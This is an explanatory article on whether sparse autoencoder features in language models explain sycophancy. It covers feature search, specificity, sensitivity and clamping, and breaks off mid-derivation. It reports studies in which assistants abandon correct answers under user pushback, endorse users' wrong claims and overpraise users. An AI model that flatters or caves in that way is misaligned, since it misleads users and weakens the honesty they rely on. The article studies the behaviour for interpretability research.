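# Sparse autoencoder features for flattery and agreement in production language models

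## What sparse autoencoder features are, and what counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to flatter users or affirm what they believe, sometimes making its answers less accurate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into a very large set of components, called features. Each feature pairs a direction in the space of the model's activity with a number, called its activation, that measures how strongly that direction is present at a given point in a text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported millions of such features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including some that concerned sycophancy. Claude 3 Sonnet was then one of Anthropic's production models, meaning models that a company serves to the public.

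That finding raises the central question about these features, which is whether a "flattery feature" explains why a model that contains one flatters people or agrees with them. If it does, turning the feature down would make the model stop, but this explanation may be wrong.

### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the update that one layer makes in two steps:

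$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell))$$

LN rescales the vector. Attn, the attention step, brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Since both steps only add to the vector, information that an early layer adds can remain available to much later ones. The vector at the end of a user's message therefore holds information about the whole message and the words the model is likely to produce next, so it is a natural place to look for the origins of a flattering reply.

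Work on SAEs rests on two hypotheses about what this vector contains. The linear representation hypothesis is that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the space. If one direction stands for praise, the vector's extent along it measures how strongly praise is represented. The superposition hypothesis is that a network holds more of these directions than the space has dimensions.

A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because the concepts' directions need only be nearly perpendicular. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The drawback is interference, which means that a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other concept that is present. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,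 point out that the arrangement is useful only if each concept is rare. A passage of ordinary text touches on only a handful of the thousands of possible subjects, so most of the possible interference never arises.

### How the autoencoder finds them

Cunningham and colleagues used the simplest version of the method, on models whose residual streams had 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a longer list of feature activations $c$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

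$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per feature, and row $j$ is that feature's direction $f_j$, scaled to length 1. The vector $b$ holds adjustable offsets, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

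The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to $\alpha$ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes the autoencoder towards describing each vector with few active features.

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates both terms. In it, the residual stream has two dimensions, and the dictionary (the full set of features) has three entries: praise, along (1, 0); arithmetic, along (−0.5, 0.87); and French, along (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions are 120 degrees apart. The offsets are zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

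A text full of compliments produces the vector (2, 0). Multiplying by $M$ gives 2 for praise and −1 for each of the other two features. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only praise is active, at 2, and the reconstruction is exact. The loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Activations of 3, 1 and 1 would also reconstruct the vector exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but the loss would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty gives a lower loss to the first, which a person would find easier to read.

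Suppose a text contains praise at strength 2 and arithmetic at strength 1, so the vector is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 1.5 for praise, about 0 for arithmetic and −1.5 for French, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction has a squared error of about 0.75. Someone who looked only at the feature activations would conclude that the text contained a moderate amount of praise and no arithmetic. The overlaps are much smaller in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the problem is milder, but an inactive feature is still only weak evidence that the model is not representing the concept.

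For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used a version with separate weights for the encoder and the decoder:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\rVert_2\right]$$

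Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the decoder vector that gives its direction. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening vectors, without making the activations sparser. The encoder determines when a feature responds, and the decoder determines what is added to the residual stream when someone artificially raises the feature's activation. The two have separate weights, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

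The decomposition is also approximate. Reconstructions from the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its features were "dead", meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. All three dictionaries covered only one layer, in the middle of the model.

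The autoencoder learns directions from vectors, and its loss does not refer to flattery or any other concept. People, or other language models, name the directions afterwards.

### Praise and agreement

In everyday English, sycophancy mainly means flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from five online dictionaries, and all five describe insincere, servile or self-seeking praise. Research on language models has mostly measured instead whether a model endorses what the user believes. A feature that matches the dictionary sense of "sycophancy" may therefore have little to do with the behaviour that most benchmarks score.

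*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer. When $y = c$, the agreement is genuine if $c = y^*$ and sycophantic if $c \neq y^*$. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise directed at the user, whether or not the claim is correct.

If a user writes "I believe 18 - 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks, a reply of 5 is sycophantic agreement. A reply that calls the user brilliant but gives 6 is sycophantic praise without agreement, and one that calls the user brilliant and gives 5 is both. If the user had claimed 6, a reply of 6 would have been genuine agreement, even though the model would still be repeating the user's number. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a case only if the model answers correctly when asked the question neutrally, because otherwise a model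 that was bad at subtraction would look sycophantic.

Their definition covers praise whether or not the user deserved it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, counts only the excess. It scores the praise $P$ in a reply, estimates the praise $W$ that the situation warrants, and computes $\max(0, P - W)$. Warranted praise rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the ability one would expect of that user, so "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who has done the same. How much praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.581, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A feature direction that tracks enthusiastic wording could score very well as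 a detector of praise without carrying any information about whether the praise was earned.

The definition of sycophantic agreement requires a correct answer to compare with, so it does not apply to the many questions that have none. Opinion-conditioned agreement is an answer that changes because the user has stated a view on the question. An example prompt is "I think cities should ban cars from their centres. Do you agree or disagree with such a ban?" A model that agrees might favour the ban anyway, so the test is to ask again with the opposite view stated, or with none, and see whether the answer changes.

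Identity-conditioned agreement occurs when a model changes its answer because of who the user says they are, even though the user gives no view on the question. For example, a model might answer "I am a lifelong conservative from rural Texas. Should the government raise the minimum wage?" differently from the same question asked by a lifelong progressive in Boston. Users can also identify themselves by their level of expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses self-descriptions ranging from beginner upwards, such as a novice in high-school statistics who has just started exploring the topic, and pairs each with a third-person version about someone else.

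Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a general rule that fits all of these cases. A reply is sycophantic only if the user gave some cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the reply shifted towards that cue, and the shift made the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a correction or leaving a bad premise unexamined. Warmth, praise or agreement alone does not qualify. The rule is still a proposal, supported by a 48-item pilot, but it raises a problem for naming features, because people usually name them by reading single texts, and a single text can't show how the reply differs from the one the model would have given without the cue.

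Ordinary readers also seem to perceive sycophancy as more than one thing. When Rehani and colleagues had 877 people across three studies rate chatbot conversations, the ratings formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes flattery) and excitement. The factors were weakly to moderately correlated, from 0.27 to 0.62. These findings concern human perception and leave open how a model represents the same behaviours internally.

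### How researchers first measured it

Perez and colleagues (2022) produced an early test of whether models agree with users' opinions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that the user gives a personal background and some core beliefs, then asks which of two stances the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs, so random guessing would score 50%. When Yang and colleagues reran the test on three small open models, the finished versions scored between 91.7% and 93.5%, and the same models before any instruction training scored about 72%. Because the prompts state the user's identity and opinions together, we can't tell from a high score which of the two influenced the answer.

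Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved to production models and freer text in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, testing five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) in four ways. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also went along with users who credited famous poems to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

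Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy partly to training on human preferences, because they found that people's ratings somewhat favour replies that match the user's views. Yang and colleagues dispute this emphasis. In their three models, sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began, and preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two behaviours with different origins, which suggests that both accounts might be partly right. One of these behaviours, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every model after further training.

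*Sycophantic Praise* later found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates differed sharply between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry, so testing a flattery feature only on factual questions could miss most of the behaviour. These models are no longer the newest, and Anthropic has described sycophancy as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5.

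The choice of scorer also matters. Judged against human labels, the paper's own measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 as a general-purpose judge. The scorer's errors affect any experiment that reports less flattery after changing a feature.

### Three claims about a flattery feature

People who say that a model "has a flattery feature" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

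The weakest claim is that the feature responds to flattery. Supporting it requires showing that flattery is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. But the feature might respond to a courtier's speech in a novel, a complaint about an obsequious colleague, or a user's compliments to the model, and in none of these cases is the model flattering anyone. Templeton and colleagues likewise warn that a model can represent lying, and be capable of it, without actually lying.

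A stronger claim is that increasing the feature's activation causes flattery. Researchers test this by clamping the activation, or holding it at a chosen value, usually a multiple of its observed maximum, while the model runs. In the toy case, clamping praise from 0 to 5 adds (5, 0) to the residual stream whatever the text is about. If the model then gives compliments, later layers do turn that direction into praise. But the clamped value may be far above those in normal use, and the direction may be only one of several ways the model can produce a compliment.

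Answering the central question requires showing that the feature causes the model's unprompted flattery. The feature should be active when the model overpraises in ordinary replies, where nobody has altered the activations. Ablation (removing the feature's contribution, usually by clamping it to zero) should then reduce the praise and leave the rest of the reply intact. A feature can respond to flattery and produce it under clamping but still fail this test, either because it is inactive in ordinary conversation or because other directions produce the same flattery when it is removed. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

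A feature that passes the test for praise would still need a separate test for agreement, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two behaviours followed separate directions in their experiments. The test for opinion-conditioned agreement is stricter. The feature's activation would have to differ between two prompts that are identical except for the user's stated view, and ablating the feature would have to make the two answers converge.

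## Finding a candidate feature and checking what it responds to

To test a flattery feature, a researcher must first find one among millions of unnamed directions. Templeton and colleagues trained their three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Even the smallest was far too large for a person to read through.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) | Sycophancy features described |
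|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | sycophantic praise |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | none |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | empathy, sarcastic praise |

A feature's name combines its dictionary and its number, so 1M/847723 is feature 847,723 in the smallest dictionary.

The size of a dictionary limits what a search can find. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared how often a concept appeared in text with whether a dictionary had a feature for it. The chance of having a feature passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly once in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary and once in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. Servile praise probably exceeds this frequency, since it is common in films and novels, but a narrower behaviour, such as an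 AI system overrating a user's business plan, may not.

Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The model can also represent a concept through a combination of broader features.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. If praise splits similarly, the single praise feature in the 1M dictionary may have several narrower counterparts in the 34M dictionary. The 34M dictionary has a feature for exaggerated descriptions of products and another for getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, but Templeton and colleagues do not report how close either is to the praise feature.

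*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online soon after the paper, gives a reason to doubt that the dictionaries contain the same features. Of 22 safety-related features that the paper lists from the 1M dictionary, only seven had a counterpart among those it lists from the 34M dictionary. A commenter replied that the lists were probably incomplete and that a proper search would find more matches, which the notes' author accepted as plausible. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries differ, but it is a good reason to state which dictionary a "flattery feature" comes from.

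### Searching with prompts and neighbours

The main method was to write a short text about the concept, run it through the model, and list the features with the highest activations on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features responded to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
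- the names of particular bridges
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu

Someone looking for a feature for the bridge itself would want only one of these. On many prompts the top of the list is less useful, because the strongest features concern punctuation, syntax or single words.

Templeton and colleagues often used sets of prompts to find features, keeping those that were active on every positive prompt and discarding those that were also active on negative prompts. In one search, the positive prompts were questions to Claude about itself, such as how it was feeling, and the negative prompt asked about the weather. The remaining features included one for robots and one for people who say they are fine without meaning it.

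The choice of negative prompts largely determines which features a search for flattery finds. Suppose the positive prompts are a courtier addressing a king, a junior employee gushing over the boss's slides, and a fan letter. If the only negative prompt is a weather report, a feature that responds to any favourable opinion will pass the filter. Adding a well-earned compliment as a second negative prompt should remove that feature.

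Also adding a complaint about an obsequious colleague, to exclude features that respond to talk about flattery, might discard the best candidate. Templeton and colleagues found that features often respond both to examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it.

After a search finds one good feature, its neighbours are worth examining. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two features' decoder vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and further away they found features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. The same method works across dictionaries, so it could show whether 1M/847723 has split into several features in a larger one. Another method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output instead of by their activation.

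Templeton and colleagues list the sycophancy feature among seven that they found quickly using only one or two example texts. They also used the same few texts to build directions without a dictionary, by subtracting the model's activity on the negative texts from its activity on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that most activated them. With so few examples, the dictionary gave more readable candidates. The researchers did not test whether this advantage would hold with hundreds of examples.

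### The three features and their top examples

Templeton and colleagues describe three features under the heading of sycophancy. For each they print five short excerpts, chosen from the 20 texts on which the feature was most active.

The excerpts for sycophantic praise (1M/847723) are all film or television dialogue. One speaker toasts the Emperor Nero as the greatest and most popular of men, another tells a master that his wisdom is unquestionable, and a third addresses someone as "your Czarness". A fourth lists a man's virtues (handsome, elegant, strong, powerful), and a fifth compliments a "generous and gracious man". In most of the excerpts, a subordinate praises someone powerful, which fits the dictionary definitions of sycophancy well. However, the list of virtues is in the third person, so the feature does not seem to be limited to praise addressed to the person being praised.

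The second feature (34M/19922975) has the nickname "yeah, me too", and an appendix describes it as expressions of empathy or of relating to someone else's experience. Its five excerpts are also dialogue, and in each a speaker claims to share something with another person: having braces, being Jewish, drinking, being an orphan, or never having really met one's parents. At least two of the speakers are not expressing sympathy. The orphan appears to be rebutting an excuse, and the drinker goes on to say that he never learned how to kill someone. "Claims to have something in common" would describe the excerpts better than "empathy". None of the speakers endorses an opinion, so the excerpts are not evidence that this feature is linked to opinion-conditioned agreement.

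The examples for the sarcastic praise feature (34M/19415708) come mostly from internet forums. One poster tells another that his massive intellect is wasted on the site, and another asks for more "amazing market insight". The model appears to have a separate feature for praise meant as an insult, which suggests that it distinguishes between different uses of very similar words. Templeton and colleagues do not report the sycophantic praise feature's activations on these texts, so that feature may also respond to sarcasm.

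An appendix also mentions an "agreement" feature but gives no examples. Anyone interested in sycophantic agreement would need to see what activates the feature, since it may respond the same way to agreement with a true statement and agreement with a false one.

The text of Templeton and colleagues' paper twice gives the praise feature's number as 1M/847723, but the figure showing the effect of clamping the feature has 1M/844723. The figure's number is probably a misprint, because the sentence introducing the feature already had 847723 when the paper appeared online in May 2024.

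### What examples from ordinary text can show

Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text similar to part of Claude's original training data. That text contained no conversations in the format used with Claude, in which labels mark the human's and the assistant's turns. Neither did The Pile and Common Crawl, the two public text collections that the top examples come from. Film dialogue and forum posts therefore predominate partly because of where they looked for examples. Even if the praise feature were very active whenever Claude overpraised a user's poem, no such reply could have appeared among its top examples.

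The examples indicate that some extravagant praise in ordinary text activates the feature very strongly. They don't establish whether the feature is active in Claude's conversations and, if so, in whose turn.

There is some reason to expect a flattery feature found in other kinds of text to respond to an assistant's flattery too. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for dialogue and assistants (1M/80091) whose examples come from interviews and scripts, and it was active on a wide range of prompts in Claude's own format. Some features were also active on relevant images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. But a feature for dialogue in general would be expected to respond to any conversation, while a flattery feature whose examples involve courtiers and emperors might not respond when an assistant calls a mediocre poem lovely.

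A direct check would compare the feature's activation on two sets of replies to the same prompts, one in which the model overpraised the user and one in which it did not. A researcher would record the activation at every token and keep the user's turn separate from the model's. Templeton and colleagues report no such measurement for the praise feature.

The lack of conversations in the training data may also have affected which features the autoencoder learned. If a model represents "I am about to please this user" in a way that rarely occurs in ordinary text, an autoencoder trained only on such text is unlikely to learn a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues list the absence of conversation data as a limitation and say they would like to include such data in future.

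### Searching by label

Outside Anthropic, many searches begin with labels instead of prompts. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short label describing it, and researchers search the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models, lists a Llama 3.1 8B feature that GPT-4o-mini labeled "references to praise and commendation". This feature would be an obvious match in a search for flattery, but it comes from layer 1, near the start of the network, where the model has done little processing of context. It may therefore respond to little more than the vocabulary of praise.

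In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used labels on a larger scale. They worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a dictionary of about 65,000 features from its 25th layer. They used 50 multiple-choice questions, each with a sycophantic answer and its opposite. They kept every feature that was more active on average with the sycophantic answers, then gave GPT-4o-mini each feature's label and asked whether it was related to sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini accepted 8 features and rejected 100.

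They then looked for relevant features that the 50 questions had failed to activate. For each remaining feature $c$, they turned its label into a vector $e_c$ that represents the label's meaning, and computed a score:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\cos(e_c,e_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\cos(e_c,e_i)$$

$R$ is the set of accepted features and $N$ is the set of rejected ones. A high score means a label resembles the accepted labels more than the rejected ones. After a further check, 12 of the highest-scoring features remained, which brought the total to 20.

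The score compares descriptions of features without using the model's activity, so any mistake in a label affects the selection. The selection also depends on the prompt's definition of sycophancy, which Wang and colleagues gave as putting agreement with the user's beliefs ahead of honest and accurate information. The five accepted features they print all have labels about agreement, affirmation or consensus, and none mentions praise. They also list one of the five, "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", as relevant to corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. This feature would presumably also be active when a model correctly agreed that Paris is the capital of France.

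The labels can also be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given feature. In early trials, adding the feature's automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it than showing the examples alone. They attribute this to labels sometimes being too general. Searching by label quickly produces a list of candidates, but a person still has to read the examples behind each label and run their own prompts.

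### Decomposing a steering vector

Another way to find features is to start with a direction that already changes the behaviour. To build one, researchers collect activations from matched examples and take the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\right]$$

Here $X$ is a set of questions, $y_+$ is an answer that shows the behaviour, $y_-$ is one that does not, and $a$ is the residual-stream vector at the answer. The vector $v$ is a difference-of-means direction, which researchers call a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to change its output. If adding $v$ makes a model more sycophantic, it seems natural to run $v$ through the sparse autoencoder and read off the features it contains.

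Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder gives misleading results. Their main case was corrigibility in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, with 340 pairs of prompts. As a control, they ran a vector of zeros through the same autoencoder. Feature 4888 was the strongest for both vectors, with an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. Four of the top five features were the same, which indicates that the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's offsets.

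Those offsets are useful for ordinary activations, which contain a large component that is present whatever the text. In the direction of feature 4888, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder cancels it with a positive offset of 86.20. A steering vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another lacks this component, but the encoder still adds the offset. Scaling the vector up to the usual length does not help, because the component is still missing.

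The other problem is that a steering vector often points away from some features, but the encoder cannot return a negative activation. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the features active on positive or negative prompts were more active on the negative ones.

The three-feature dictionary in the previous section, with directions for praise (1, 0), arithmetic (−0.5, 0.87) and French (−0.5, −0.87), shows what goes wrong. A steering vector of (−1, 0) means "less praise". The encoder computes −1 for praise and 0.5 for each of the other two, then sets the −1 to zero. Someone reading the result would conclude that the vector adds arithmetic and French and has nothing to do with praise. Mayne and colleagues found this happening in Gemma, where a feature that was rarely active on any of the prompts appeared in the decomposition because it pointed almost opposite to a feature that mattered.

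They propose encoding the positive and negative examples separately, then subtracting the feature activations. In the toy case, if the positive example is (1, 0) and the negative example is (2, 0), praise is active at 1 and 2 respectively, which gives the correct difference of −1. Wang and colleagues computed their starting list this way. The drawback is that each comparison includes the errors of two reconstructions.

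A different remedy, gradient pursuit, bypasses the encoder and searches for a few features whose directions add up to the steering vector. Researchers tried it on Phi-3 Mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, using a vector built from sycophantic and non-sycophantic multiple-choice answers. When they added the vector, the model agreed that everyone should eat candy for every meal.

The search returned three features. One was most active on answers to questions, including some wrong answers, another on repeated phrases, and the third just after someone had chosen a multiple-choice answer. None was recognisably about praise or agreement. Adding the three together steered the model less effectively than the original vector. The same researchers also found no small set of features that reproduced the effect in two Gemma models.

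The method can work, since on Phi-3 Mini it also split a vector for refusing requests into two features that did concern refusal. The sycophancy vector may have captured the multiple-choice format along with the behaviour. There may also have been no small set of features in those dictionaries that corresponded to sycophancy.

### Specificity

However a candidate feature is found, its name is a guess until someone checks it. Checking it involves measuring specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies contain flattery, and a feature is active in 40 replies, of which 38 are flattering. Its specificity is 95% (38 of 40), but its sensitivity is only 38% (38 of 100).

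To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's description with about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. It used a four-point scale:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the active words
- 2: it is loosely related to the active words, or related to the text around them
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active words

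Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its description closely, and the match worsened as activations weakened. But the four features tested were about the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because they were easy to interpret, and warn that they are not representative. They published no such scores for the praise, empathy or sarcasm features.

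We can learn little about praise from the results for the bridge. A scorer can easily see whether a passage mentions a bridge, but whether praise is sycophantic depends on what the person deserves and what the speaker wants, and neither may be clear from a short excerpt. The label "sycophantic praise" would therefore be much harder to score than "praise", which would be fairly easy. A feature might score highly for "sycophantic praise" only because the scorer treated all effusive praise as sycophantic.

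Handmade tests can separate such possibilities, and Templeton and colleagues ran a good series of them on a feature for errors in computer code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python but inactive on misspelled words in English prose, which ruled out a general detector of spelling mistakes. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on errors with no misspelling, such as division by zero, so it was not limited to Python or to misspellings.

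A comparable series for the praise feature would vary one thing at a time. The same compliment could be deserved or undeserved, sincere or sarcastic, aimed at the listener or at someone absent, and spoken by the user or by the model. The series would need only a few dozen prompts. If the feature responded equally to deserved and undeserved praise, "effusive praise" would be the better name.

### Strong and weak activations

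*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects more broadly to how features are named. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, but most of its activations are much weaker. According to the author, the text at a median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge, even by *Scaling Monosemanticity*'s own scoring. The author estimates by eye from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. On this view, an alarm set to sound whenever the code-error feature is active would mostly give false alarms, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

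Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that very weak activations are not especially meaningful and that the largest ones influence the model's behaviour most. Setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also suggest why specificity falls. The model may use a weak activation to represent a related idea, or low confidence that the concept is present. Features may also interfere with each other, and the description may be slightly wrong.

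The two positions are compatible because one is based on the number of activations and the other on their strength. Suppose a feature activates at strength 1 on nine unrelated texts and at strength 20 on one piece of flattery. The name "flattery" fits 10% of its activations but 69% of their total strength (20 out of 29). A commenter on the notes proposed measuring features by strength. Anthropic's researchers later used a similar method in an evaluation on their Transformer Circuits Thread, weighting each example in proportion to how close its activation came to the feature's maximum.

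Weighting examples by activation strength is a reasonable way to decide what a feature mainly does, but it is not enough to show that the feature detects flattery in a chatbot. The praise feature's top examples are all extreme praise. If activation rises with the intensity of the praise, an assistant that calls an ordinary question excellent would activate the feature much less than a toast to Nero does, and the feature's name is least reliable at those weaker activations. Anyone who reports that the feature was "active" in a reply should also give the activation as a share of the feature's maximum and show other texts with similar activation.

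### Sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in each case. Sycophancy has no comparable set of agreed examples. A feature may also represent something narrower than its name suggests. If 1M/847723 represents servile praise of rulers, it will correctly stay inactive on most flattery.

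Tian and colleagues measure a feature's sensitivity without relying on its name. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activated it. This test is easier for a feature to pass than one that requires it to respond to everything a person would call flattery, because the new texts resemble the feature's own examples.

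In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 1,347 features that automatic scoring rated as highly interpretable did well, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor writing does not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

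A readable set of examples is usually, though not always, a sign that the feature responds reliably to similar text. The figures probably overstate this reliability somewhat, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare in their sample or that depended on more context than a snippet of about 20 tokens. At this dictionary size, these filters removed 79% of the features. They would probably also remove a feature for undeserved praise, because whether praise is deserved often depends on something the user wrote much earlier.

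Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven types of autoencoder tested, on two small models. The basic type, which is closest to the one used for Claude 3 Sonnet, was consistently among the less sensitive. No one has published the same test for the Claude dictionaries. If the trend continues at that scale, features from the 34M dictionary would miss more of the relevant text than those from the 1M dictionary.

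One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not activate on algebra because the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature. A general praise feature could similarly stay inactive on praise for poems or business plans. Repeating the search by prompts on the flattering replies that the first candidate missed would show which features were active instead.

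## Clamping a flattery feature and reading the result

A feature could respond reliably to flattery without affecting what the model writes, because later layers might not use it. To rule this out, Templeton and colleagues clamped many of their features, including the one for sycophantic praise.

### How clamping works

Clamping happens at the layer whose activity the autoencoder learned to rebuild, which in Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle one. At each token position, the procedure is:

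1. Run the model up to that layer and take the residual-stream vector, $x$.
2. Encode $x$ into feature activations and rebuild it from them, which gives the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.
3. Subtract to find the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and keep it.
4. Replace one feature's activation with the chosen value, leave the others as they were, and decode again to get a modified reconstruction, $\hat{x}'$.
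5. Add the error back and run the later layers on $\hat{x}' + e$.

If researchers discarded the reconstruction error, the later layers would receive an incomplete copy of the vector, and a change in the reply might come from the missing part instead of from clamping the feature.

Let $f$ be the feature's current activation, $a$ the value the researcher chooses, and $d$ the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Everything else in the calculation cancels out:

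$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + (a - f)\,d$$

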